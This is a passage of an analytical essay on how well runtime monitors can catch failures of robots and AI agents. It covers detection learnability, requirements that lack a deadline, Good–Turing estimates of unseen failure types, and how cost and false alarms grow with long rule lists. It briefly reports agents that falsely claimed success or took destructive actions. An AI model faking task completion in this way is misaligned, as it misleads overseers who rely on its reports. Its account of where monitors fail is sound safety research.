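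This standard is stricter than most owners need, because they know their robot fails less than 71% of the time. They would accept flat images, but the monitor would then miss 40% of the caught lids, no matter how many successful runs it had learned from.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is not learnable across all situations if $H$ meets three conditions. For every possible input, $H$ contains a detector that rejects it. There is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in $H$ can accept. And $H$ has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its detectors can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Roughly speaking, the unfamiliar data may lie in any of the gaps between familiar examples, and a set of detectors with limited flexibility cannot exclude every pattern of gaps. Ordinary classification is normally learnable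 when the VC dimension is finite, so detecting the unfamiliar is harder in this respect.

For standard fully connected networks, detection across all situations without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. (Digital images are finite in number, but there are far too many for this to help much.)

The theorems do not rule out useful detectors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang et al., 2024), an extended version of the work, shows that detection can be learnable when unfamiliar data stay at least some fixed distance from familiar data, given a suitable set of detectors. It leaves open the case where the two are close. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several of the negative results become positive when the same guarantee need not hold uniformly across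 all cases.

A lid on the floor looks very different from anything in the successful runs, but a lid caught one centimetre open may look very similar to a closed one. A side camera would help because its images would distinguish closed lids from caught ones, which more overhead pictures of closed lids cannot do.

### Requirements without a deadline

Even a monitor with perfect sensors has only a finite record. Engineers who study runtime verification call a record a bad prefix if every possible continuation breaks the requirement, and a good prefix if every one satisfies it.

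A monitor can report a violation of the requirement "never tip an open box". Once the robot has tipped one, nothing it does later can change that, so the record is a bad prefix. The requirement "eventually close the lid" is different. However long the record, even 10,000 steps, if the lid is still open the robot could close it at the next step. The record is therefore not a bad prefix, and the monitor can never report a violation.

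| Requirement | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never tip an open box | Yes | No |
| Eventually close the lid | No | Yes |
| Close the lid within 50 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Keep returning to the charger, forever | No | No |

For the requirement in the last row, every record is an "ugly prefix", meaning that no finite continuation of it could show whether the requirement is met. For some other requirements, only some records are ugly prefixes. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses a condition that must hold now and also recur forever. If the condition does not hold now, the monitor can report a violation at once. If it does, no finite record can show whether it will keep recurring.

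A requirement can be "monitorable" in the technical sense even if no monitor could detect its failure. The term means only that every record has some finite continuation that leads to a definite verdict. Bollig proves that requirements like the first two in the table meet this definition, but for "eventually close the lid", the only definite verdict a monitor can reach is success.

When a single task ends, a monitor can judge whether it failed. If the robot switches itself off with the lid open, it has plainly failed. A benchmark's step limit also forces an end at which to judge the run. But a verdict that arrives only at the end gives no time to intervene, and standing instructions, such as "keep the kitchen tidy" or "answer every customer", have no last step.

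If a required action has a deadline, a finite record can show that the agent failed to do it. For example, "close the lid within 50 steps" is equivalent to "never reach step 50 without having closed the lid". *ProbGuard* (2025) translates driving rules that require a response within a set time in a similar way. It also estimates the probability that an agent will break a rule later, so it can act before there is a definite verdict, though the estimate's accuracy depends on how well it models the agent's behaviour.

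According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, a simple logic about past events can express "an alarm sounds within $k$ steps" but not a limit on the false-alarm rate over a moving time window. To check that limit, the monitor needs a language that supports counting.

Someone still has to choose the deadline. If successful runs take between 20 and 60 steps, a deadline of 50 steps causes false alarms on the slow ones, while a deadline of 100 leaves a robot that stalled at step 10 idle for another 90. In an open-ended setting, the right deadline for an unfamiliar task may be unknown.

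A deadline is also useless if the monitor relies on the agent to report that the work is done. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, a monitor that accepted the agent's false claims of success would have recorded 64 deadlines as met. To enforce a deadline for closing a lid, the monitor needs its own evidence that the lid is closed.

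## How much of what goes wrong a list can cover

A list's coverage is the share of future failures that belong to a type on the list, not the share of types it includes. Suppose the household robot's list of anticipated failures has a single entry, "lid left ajar". If 90 of the robot's next 100 failures are open lids, the list covers 90% of them, even if the other ten are all of different types.

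Coverage limits what a monitor built from the list can catch. If $C$ is the coverage, and the monitor catches a share $r_{\text{named}}$ of the failures on the list and $r_{\text{new}}$ of all others, its recall is

$$R = C\,r_{\text{named}} + (1-C)\,r_{\text{new}}.$$

A rule about lids catches almost nothing else, so $r_{\text{new}}$ is close to zero. With 90% coverage and a rule that catches 80% of open lids, recall is 72%. A classifier trained on labelled failures may do a little better, because it sometimes flags new failures that resemble its examples.

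### The chance that the next failure is new

Nobody can count the types of failure that have not happened yet, but past failures give some indication of how often new types will appear. Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, published the standard method and credited Alan Turing with the formula. If a record contains $n$ failures, and $f_1$ types appear in it exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

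$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

With 500 failures and 40 types seen only once, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is 40/500, or 8%. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, also uses the inverse, the expected wait for something new, which here is 12.5 failures.

We can see why the formula works by removing one failure from the record and checking whether the other 499 include another of the same type. If they don't, that failure would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. This is true of the 40 failures whose type appears only once, or 8% of the record, so the chance that the 501st failure will be of a new type should also be about 8%.

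The estimate is slightly biased, by at most 0.4 percentage points for 500 failures, according to a bound in Lee and Böhme's *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024). Random error matters more. If another 15 types had each appeared twice, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, and halving it would take roughly four times as many failures.

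Estimates from small records are much less reliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear only once, so the estimate is 3 of 15, or 20%, close to the 21% that the researchers assumed to be the true value. If one of those three answers had instead repeated the most common meaning, the estimate would have been 13%.

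The formula counts only failure types that have already occurred. If the designers also listed types they foresaw but had never seen, the list would cover somewhat more than 92%.

### When the record misleads

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each failure is drawn independently from the same fixed mix of failure types. Updating the policy changes that mix. After a software release, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon at stopped school buses, and failures recorded before the release would have been a poor guide to how often this new fault would appear. Moving the system to a new environment, such as another kitchen, also changes the mix. An engineer can discard the old failures after each change, but the estimate then relies on a short record and has a wide margin of error.

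Software testing provides evidence of how large the error can be. In fuzzing, a tool runs a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. Greybox fuzzers use feedback from earlier runs to choose later inputs, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises as testing continues. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unchanging conditions substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop too early, when it would take orders of magnitude more testing to reach the intended level of risk.

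Failures that arrive together cause an error in the opposite direction. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which, after 99 test runs, only four parts of the code have been reached exactly once, so the estimate is 4%. The 100th run then enters a long, rarely used branch. This raises the number of parts reached once to 1,021 and the estimate to 1,021%, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method cut the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

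The same correction makes sense for AI agents, because one mistake often leads to several more. Counting every mistake in a bad run as an independent observation overstates the amount of evidence in the record.

For unregistered failures, the biggest problem is that many are never recorded. Suppose a company learns of failures only from a monitor that detects only the types on its list. No type outside the list can be recorded, so the number of types seen once soon falls to zero. The estimate of unseen types, which is based on that number, then falls to zero too, however many other things are going wrong. To avoid this, the company has to find failures in some other way, such as having people inspect a random sample of runs, including runs without an alarm.

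### Diminishing returns

A list covers most failures cheaply if a few types account for nearly all of them. To see what happens otherwise, imagine that there are 10,000 types, and that the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real system. The $k$ commonest types then cover

$$C_k = \frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k}{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{10{,}000}}$$

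of all failures.

| Types on the list | Failures covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 3,760 | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in the length of the list, up to the full 10,000 types, adds about 23 percentage points to the share of failures it covers. The most common type accounts for one failure in ten and the thousandth most common for about one in 9,800, though a rule for the thousandth may take just as much work to write and test.

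This table also assumes that the designers know which types are most common. If they instead listed each type when it first occurred, the first 500 failures would give them about 290 types, about 240 of them seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate would then be 48%, compared with 8% in the earlier example. After 5,000 failures it would still be about 25%.

Koopman (2018) makes a similar argument about self-driving cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Imagine two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One faces 100 possible kinds of surprise and the other 100,000, all equally common. Both cars drive a billion test miles, and their engineers fix every problem that comes up. The last row of the table applies the Good–Turing formula to Koopman's numbers.

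| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is new | Close to 0% | About 99% |

The two cars had the same accident record before the fixes, but a billion miles of testing made one nearly perfect and left the other almost unchanged. Koopman calls this limit a ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if the world contains enough rare surprises (a "heavy tail"), engineers who test a car on the road and fix each failure they find may never make it acceptably safe. The car would also need a way to detect that it has met a surprise.

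Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate the point, so they do not show which car is more realistic. In the 2018 slides, the heading "Heavy Tail Distribution" ends with a question mark. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman is more confident and calls the number of rare situations infinite for practical purposes.

### Do a few types dominate?

Some evidence supports a more optimistic view of how much a list can cover. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many of the situations behind robotaxi incidents, such as encounters with school buses, are too common to count as edge cases. Software agents also tend to go wrong in a few broad ways. Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 mistakes from their corpus of agent runs into ten families. Faulty actions and faulty planning made up 69% of the mistakes, and the five rarest families together made up less than 9%.

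However, the order of the families depends on whether one counts all mistakes or only first mistakes. Faulty actions are 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, because many of them, such as repeating a command that has already failed, follow from an earlier error. A list ordered by raw frequency would therefore put many symptoms of earlier errors near the top. A monitor can still make good use of these symptoms, but it may detect them only after the damage has been done.

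A common type of situation may also include many rare ones. Koopman compares two stop signs, each with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. People, poles and stop signs are ordinary, and only the combination is unusual. Listing "stop signs" therefore does not cover every case that involves one.

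This is a bigger problem for the policy than for a monitor. The policy has to act correctly in each combination, whereas a monitor can cover many causes with one rule about the outcome, such as an alarm for passing a school bus's extended stop arm. The monitor therefore has a shorter tail to cover, but somebody would still have to think of another rule for the construction worker's sign.

### Rare failures that do the most harm

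A list can cover most failures and still miss most of the harm. Suppose that 99 of a robot's 100 failures are lids left open, each of which spoils £1 of food, and the other is a pan of oil left on the heat, which causes £1,000 of damage. A list that contains only open lids covers 99% of the failures but only 9% of the damage.

Rare, serious events are the most likely to be missing from the record. Koopman gives the example of Powerball, where a sample of a million tickets will probably contain no prize of $1 million or more, even though many people play for those prizes.

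Designers can allow for severity by weighting each type of failure by the harm it does. They have to choose the weights, and for types that nobody has seen they can only guess. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type, but not how bad it will be.

On the other hand, designers have good reason to list some failures before they happen, because those failures would be severe. For these, foresight is probably a better guide than how often they have happened. For example, a list of kitchen hazards can include "unattended hot oil" without a record of kitchen fires.

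### How finely to divide failures

All these figures depend on what counts as one type. In the example of 500 failures, 40 types were seen once. Suppose an engineer decides that those 40 types are 20 pairs, such as "lid caught at the left corner" and "lid caught at the right corner", and merges each pair into one type. There are then 20 types seen twice and none seen once, so the estimate falls from 8% to zero, although the robot has not changed. If the engineer instead counts every failure as its own type, the estimate rises to 100%.

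Rahman and colleagues drafted a list of 88 failure types before sorting the mistakes they had collected. They based it on an initial reading of failed runs and on earlier research, and included some types that they expected but had not yet seen. Ten of the 88 never occurred. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that the list covers the possible failures instead of merely fitting their data. The ten unused types do show that the list was not merely fitted to the data, but it could still be missing some failures.

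A type may also have no recorded cases because the judges put similar mistakes under another heading. "Overconfidence" is one of the ten types they never recorded, yet they found agents that declared a task done while work clearly remained.

Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sorted the mistakes separately. They agreed fairly well on the family of each mistake (Cohen's kappa 0.66) but poorly on its specific type (kappa 0.30). If chance would produce agreement on 5% of mistakes, a kappa of 0.30 means the two models chose the same type only about a third of the time. Rahman and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from individual types. A Good–Turing estimate based on those types would also be unreliable, because the number of types seen only once could depend heavily on which model did the sorting.

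Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied the effect of finer categories directly. They sorted situations instead of failures, but the arithmetic is the same. Blind-spot mass is the share of future cases that belong to categories with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the data:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of category $x$, and $N_n(x)$ is how many of the $n$ examples belong to it. The last factor is 1 if $N_n(x)$ is below $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. When $\tau$ is 1, the Good–Turing formula estimates this quantity.

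One of their datasets came from motion sensors worn on the body. The data had 14 categories when sorted only by activity, such as walking. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of the movement made 78. As the categories became finer, the estimated share of cases in thinly covered categories grew. That share could not have fallen, because splitting a category never gives any part more examples than the whole had. The size of the increase is less certain, since the data were 1,533 overlapping five-second recordings from only two people.

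In another set of 1,674 recordings, sorted into still finer categories, about 95% of cases were in categories with fewer than five examples. The figure was also 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. Pal and colleagues conclude that the problem is general, which seems too strong. Only about 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis shared by at least five patients, which is unsurprising in such a small sample, and with more admissions sorted the same way the figure would probably fall below 95%. Pal and colleagues also calculated these results from raw counts, which give unseen categories a probability of zero, rather than from the Good–Turing formula.

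For a monitor, the most useful way to classify failures is probably to count two as the same type if the same rule would catch both. Failures at left and right corners then count as one type if a single measurement of the gap can detect either. This at least bases the estimate on what the monitor can do.

### Testing a finished list

Once designers have fixed a list, they can measure its coverage more directly by collecting new failures and counting how many don't fit any entry. Of the 6,967 mistakes that Rahman and colleagues sorted, 48 (0.7%) didn't fit any of the 88 types. At face value, the list covered more than 99% of them.

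A monitor built from that list would catch far fewer failures. The most common type is "flawed strategy", an approach that cannot solve the task, and nobody can turn that into a rule without already knowing which strategies are flawed. Even a type that seems concrete, such as "destructive action", can be hard to detect. A simple search for suspicious text would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions the researchers found. The 48 misfits also mattered more than their number suggests, because reading them led the researchers to the agents that had faked success.

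The test works best with failures that the designers had not read about when they wrote the list, and with entries specific enough to check. If 300 such failures are independent and all fit the list, the designers can be 95% confident that it covers at least 99% of failures of that kind. Showing 99.9% coverage would take about 3,000 failures that all fit. A reliable robot might take years to produce that many, and each update to its policy could mean restarting the count.

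## How cost grows as the list grows

A designer can always add to a list of failures, but a common argument against explicit supervision is that doing so does not scale. According to this argument, each added type of failure needs its own specification, data and computation, takes a share of the false alarms that users will tolerate, and needs upkeep whenever the policy changes. Each new entry also catches fewer failures than the one before. In the earlier example with 10,000 types, if every entry cost the same, catching a failure with the thousandth entry would cost about 1,000 times as much as catching one with the first.

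The argument is only as good as its premises, and they do not all hold equally well.

### Computation that monitors can share

Suppose 100 separate neural networks each check a robot's camera images for one type of failure. Each network has to interpret the image first, so 200 networks would take twice as much computation as 100. But most of that interpretation is the same for every type of failure, and one network could do that part for all of them.

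*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a monitor's work is of this kind. Its monitor uses a world model, a network that predicts how a robot's movements will change the scene. At each check, the world model predicts the effect of the movements the policy has just planned, and a small detector turns the predictions so far into a risk score. These are the times on a powerful graphics processor.

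| Part of the monitor | Time per check |
|---|---|
| Interpreting eight camera frames | 122.5 ms |
| Predicting the effect of the planned movements | 60.2 ms |
| Detector | 0.1 to 0.9 ms, depending on the design |

The monitor takes about 183 ms to run, and the world model accounts for over 99% of that time. Running 100 complete copies of the monitor one after another would take 18 seconds, while 100 detectors of the slowest design sharing one world model would take about 0.27 seconds. The 0.27-second figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers timed three designs for a single detector and did not build one detector per failure. It uses the slowest design because the fastest performed close to chance on real robots.

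The shared part can require too much computation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues warn that the world model is hard to run on a robot's own computer and may be too slow for agile tasks. Monitors such as the progress probe avoid most of this computation by reusing numbers the policy has already computed.

Rules that ordinary software can check take even less time to check. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, timed their company's rule engine, a program that compares each action an AI agent proposes with a list of rules and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The median delay was 0.4 ms with 100 rules, 3.1 ms with 1,000 and 17.2 ms with 5,000. With 5,000 rules, one check in 20 took more than 108 ms. The engine read the list from top to bottom, and the researchers put the matching rule last, so it had to read every rule. An index that found the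 relevant rules directly would slow the growth in delay.

The kind of check affected delay far more than the number of rules did. A single plug-in that searches text for personal data added about 2,400 ms on average, more than 100 times the median delay for all 5,000 rules.

Some rules need a language model to apply them. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) checks whether a request to change a computer network, such as giving a group access to a server, conflicts with existing security rules. The model compares the request with one rule at a time, so 100 rules could require 100 comparisons. A simple filter first discards every rule that has no user, group or service in common with the request. On average, it left 1.1 rules out of 10 and 9.8 out of 100.

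The filter cuts the work by a factor of ten, but the remaining work still grows in proportion to the number of rules. With 100 rules, the largest number tested, a check took between 22 and 107 seconds, depending on the language model. At the same rate, 1,000 rules would take roughly 4 to 18 minutes. Running the comparisons in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Comparing rules one at a time also misses some problems, such as several bandwidth reservations that each fit on a link but together exceed its capacity.

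### Prices and cascades

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares the price, delay and accuracy of 33 systems that screen chatbots for harmful requests and responses. It does not test agent or robot failures, but few other comparisons report all three measures together. The table shows the five systems that were best at detecting harmful responses.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Delay | Price per 1,000 checks |
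|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.243 |

Recall varies by less than two percentage points across the five systems, but the most expensive costs nearly 70 times as much as the cheapest. An operator can also cut PolyGuard's price from $0.243 to $0.003 by processing many responses together. All five would probably do worse in ordinary use, because the researchers left out borderline cases.

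These small prices add up when a monitor checks every step against every rule. With one check per step, a thousand runs of 50 steps need 50,000 checks, which would cost $0.70 with Ministral 3B or $47.50 with GPT-5.2. Checking 100 rules separately at each step would raise the cost to $70 or $4,750. The real cost would be higher, since the record of an agent's run is usually much longer than a chatbot's reply.

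The fast specialist systems are also less flexible. Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on a fixed set of harms. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave it custom lists of rules instead, and it caught only 26% of violations. A low price per check therefore does not help if the monitor cannot recognise a new entry on the list.

A cascade can reduce the cost of a more flexible monitor. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes one for Safety Reasoner, the company's internal guard model. Small, fast classifiers select which content Safety Reasoner assesses. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if the model finds a problem.

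If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of cases, the average cost per case is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

If the first check costs 1 unit per case, the second costs 100, and the first passes on 5% of cases, the average cost is 6 units per case, compared with 100 for running only the second check on every case. Using both checks in sequence lowers recall, as it did for Claude Code's monitor, because both must flag a failure to raise an alarm. If the first catches 95% of failures and the second catches 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%.

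Adding a rule to the list may also require updating the first check. Suppose a shop's first check detects insults and threats, and the shop then adds a rule against promising refunds. The guard model at the second stage can apply the new rule, but the first check will never send it a polite promise of a refund. NetInspector's filter avoids this problem for the six kinds of conflict it covers, because those conflicts arise only between rules that have something in common.

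### Reading many rules at once

A guard model can read 100 rules in one pass instead of running 100 separate checks, but it may make more mistakes. Three research groups have measured how often a model gets the whole answer right, and their results differ widely.

OpenAI gave models several written policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and OpenAI's two released guard models scored 46.3% and 43.6%. This test is strict, because a model that was right about each of ten policies 93% of the time, with independent errors, would be right about all ten only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so readers cannot convert the scores into an accuracy per policy.

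AdaGuard-8B's scores are much higher. When the list had 51 to 100 rules, it named exactly the broken rules in 77.2% of cases, about the same as its 77.1% across lists of all lengths. But half of the 1,000 test cases broke no rule, so a model that always answered "none" would score 50%. The published precision and recall imply that AdaGuard-8B correctly answered "none" in 484 of those 500 cases. Given its overall score, it therefore named exactly the broken rules in 287 of the 500 cases with a violation, or 57%.

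AdaGuard-8B also had an advantage on this test because its developers trained it on 10,939 examples made in the same way. GPT-5.2 scored only 52.7% on the test. On DynaBench, a benchmark from other researchers, GPT-5.2 scored 82.9% and AdaGuard-8B scored 70.7%.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. Each of its 1,000 conversations comes with three lists of rules and breaks, on average, between five and seven rules on each list. In the first list, each rule applies independently. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so whether one rule is broken can depend on another. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that the model has to learn from the list. The table shows how often two models identified exactly which rules were broken.

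| Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole list | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole list | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, independent | 54% | 48% | 39% | 47% |
| 29, with exceptions | 35% | 52% | 2% | 42% |
| 33, with invented concepts | 13% | 12% | 0.2% | 8% |

GPT-5.5's score on whole lists fell by 22 points from the second list to the third, though the third is only four rules longer. The invented concepts are a much more likely cause than the extra length.

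Checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on the second list from 2% to 42%, but it took about 29 calls to the model instead of one. The researchers had also arranged the relevant context for each rule beforehand, so the model did not have to search the list for exceptions. In a real deployment, someone would have to do that work or build software to do it.

We can learn little about long lists by comparing AdaGuard's 77% with GPT-5.5's 13%, because the tests differ in how many cases break no rule, how many rules a typical violation breaks, how the rules interact, and which models took part. Feng and colleagues point out that even within the AdaGuard test, the short and long lists came with different cases. A direct test would keep the cases the same and add rules that do not affect the verdict. Until someone runs one, the better-supported conclusion is that interdependent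 rules cause errors, and a long list can contain more of them.

### Sharing out the false alarms

Each monitor may have a low false-alarm rate and the whole set may still be unusable. Suppose $n$ monitors watch the same runs, and each raises a false alarm on a share $\alpha$ of successful ones. If their false alarms are independent, the share of successful runs with at least one is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

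With $\alpha$ at 1%, ten monitors raise a false alarm on 9.6% of successful runs, and 100 monitors do so on 63%.

To keep the total false-alarm rate near 5%, the designer has to hold each of the 100 monitors to about 0.05%. Raising the thresholds does this, but each monitor then misses more failures. Suppose a monitor's scores on successful runs follow a normal distribution, and its scores on the failures it is meant to catch have the same spread but average three standard deviations higher. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms catches 75% of those failures, while one that gives 0.05% catches 39%.

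The next table shows what happens as the list grows while the total stays at 5%. The fourth column gives the number of successful runs, all without a false alarm, needed to show with 95% confidence that one monitor is within its limit. The last column combines recall with the share of failures that the list covers in the earlier example with 10,000 types.

| Monitors | False-alarm rate allowed for each | Recall on its own type of failure | Clean runs to certify one monitor | Share of all failures caught |
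|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91% | about 60 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 67% | about 600 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 39% | about 6,000 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 19% | about 60,000 | 14% |

On these assumptions, going from 10 monitors to 100 gains almost nothing, and going from 100 to 1,000 makes the system worse. The added monitors cover rarer failures, but keeping total false alarms within the limit then means missing more of the common failures. If this were always true, explicit supervision would have a limit that cheaper computation could not remove.

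False alarms are often correlated, which is one of several reasons the share of successful runs flagged may be lower than the 63% expected from independent monitors. A new tablecloth might set off 30 monitors at once, but the owner is interrupted only once. If all 100 monitors always raised their false alarms on the same runs, the share would stay at 1%. If the scores of every pair of monitors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 23%. The share is highest if no two monitors ever raise a false alarm on the same run, in which case 100 monitors at 1% each would flag every successful run.

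A designer can measure the total false-alarm rate directly, without knowing the correlation. If none of the monitors raises an alarm in about 60 successful runs, the designer can be 95% confident that the total rate is below 5%, whether there are ten monitors or 1,000. Setting one budget for the whole set removes most of the growth in the fourth column, but it doesn't restore the lost recall.

Recall falls much less if failures stand out clearly. If failed runs were six standard deviations above successful ones instead of three, each of 100 monitors would still catch 99.7% of its failures. Exact rules often separate failures this clearly. A lid that is a centimetre open is far outside a two-millimetre limit if the sensor is accurate, so a household could add many such rules before false alarms became a problem.

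Proving that a rule is this reliable can still take a lot of data. Dubey's check on the form of tool results raised no false alarms in 1,825 successful runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.16%. A hundred independent checks with that rate would together flag 15% of successful runs.

A designer could also divide the budget unequally, allowing more false alarms from a monitor for unattended hot oil than from one for crooked lids, to keep recall high where a miss would do the most harm.

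### Examples and specifications

The number of runs needed to collect examples can grow faster than the list. If a robot fails in 2% of its runs and one type makes up 1% of those failures, that type occurs once in 5,000 runs, so collecting 20 examples takes about 100,000 runs. The thousandth most common type in the earlier example would occur once in about 490,000 runs. Staging or simulating failures avoids the wait, but it only works for failures someone has already thought of.

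One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to learn first from unlabelled recordings. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings from 12 robot tasks. The network learned to predict how the camera images would change after the robot's commands, to work out the commands from the change, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. The researchers then trained it to monitor four tasks, using a small set of runs in which people had marked the current phase (such as "pick" or "place"), any failure, and completion.

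With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time, better than either of two competing models did with 100. But its average precision for detecting failures, a summary of precision across all thresholds, was 46% with 52 labelled runs, compared with 59% for a fine-tuned version of Robometer. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor's figure rose to 72%. Detecting failures probably takes more labelled runs because recordings made while developing a policy mostly show normal work, with many examples of picking and placing but few of dropping.

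A guard model needs no labelled examples for a new rule, but it may be less accurate as a result. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its guard models, and says a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks.

Writing rules now takes little human work. Language models wrote the 61,699 rules in SafePyramid, and other models checked them. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the models' verdicts more than 90% of the time. But the rules and the conversations they applied to were invented, so nobody had to find out whether a real business wanted them. A household still has to decide whether its robot may throw away food that is a day past its date, and a language model can only guess what the household wants.

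Rules can also conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the list. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 100 rules form 4,950. Software such as NetInspector can search for conflicts, but a person has to decide which rule should take priority. Zhang, Hu and Gu say that adding a tool for a new kind of conflict takes little code, but that an expert still has to work out what the tool should look up.

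### Upkeep after the policy changes

A monitor trained on one policy's runs may not work for the next policy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this by training Foresight's detector on one policy's runs and using it on another's, with the same robot arm and tasks.

| Trained on | Used on | AUROC | AUROC when trained on the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.93 |
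| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Moving the detector to ACT barely reduced its performance, but moving it from ACT to π0.5 left it performing close to chance. The researchers suggest that π0.5 recovers from mistakes in ways that ACT does not. Told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, π0.5 might miss the lion, take the banana and go back for the lion. ACT tends to fail after such a miss, so a detector trained only on ACT may treat the recovery as a failure. An operator who upgrades to a more capable policy could therefore get more false alarms, because the new policy recovers from more of its mistakes.

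Rules about outcomes last longer. A limit on the gap under a lid and an alarm for passing a school bus's stop arm both apply to any policy. Thresholds on learned scores, such as CURA's, need resetting most often.

Here too, monitors can share most of the work. An operator can record one set of successful runs with the new policy and pass them through every monitor. If a person takes five minutes to confirm that a run succeeded, checking 60 runs takes five hours. Certifying each of 100 monitors separately would require 6,000 runs, which would take 500 hours to check even if all the monitors used the same runs. A team that updates its policy every month could easily spare five hours, but it would need three full-time people to certify the monitors separately.

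### Which costs remain

The scaling argument is weakest for computation. Interpreting the camera image, storing the record of a run and recalibrating after an update can each be done once for the whole list. Simple rules add computation in proportion to their number, but each takes only a few thousandths of a millisecond, so few operators would notice. The added computation becomes substantial when every rule needs its own call to a language model. Filters and cascades reduce it but don't eliminate it.

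The argument is stronger for false alarms, at least with monitors whose scores for success and failure overlap. Adding such monitors for rare failures can reduce the total number of failures caught. Better sensors would help because they separate failures from successes more clearly, but faster computers would not.

A growing list adds most to the work that people do. They have to decide what counts as a failure, settle conflicts between rules, and confirm that the runs used for calibration succeeded. Language models can draft the rules and suggest answers, which makes each decision quicker. But the number of decisions still grows with the list, and people have the fewest examples to guide them on the rarest failures.
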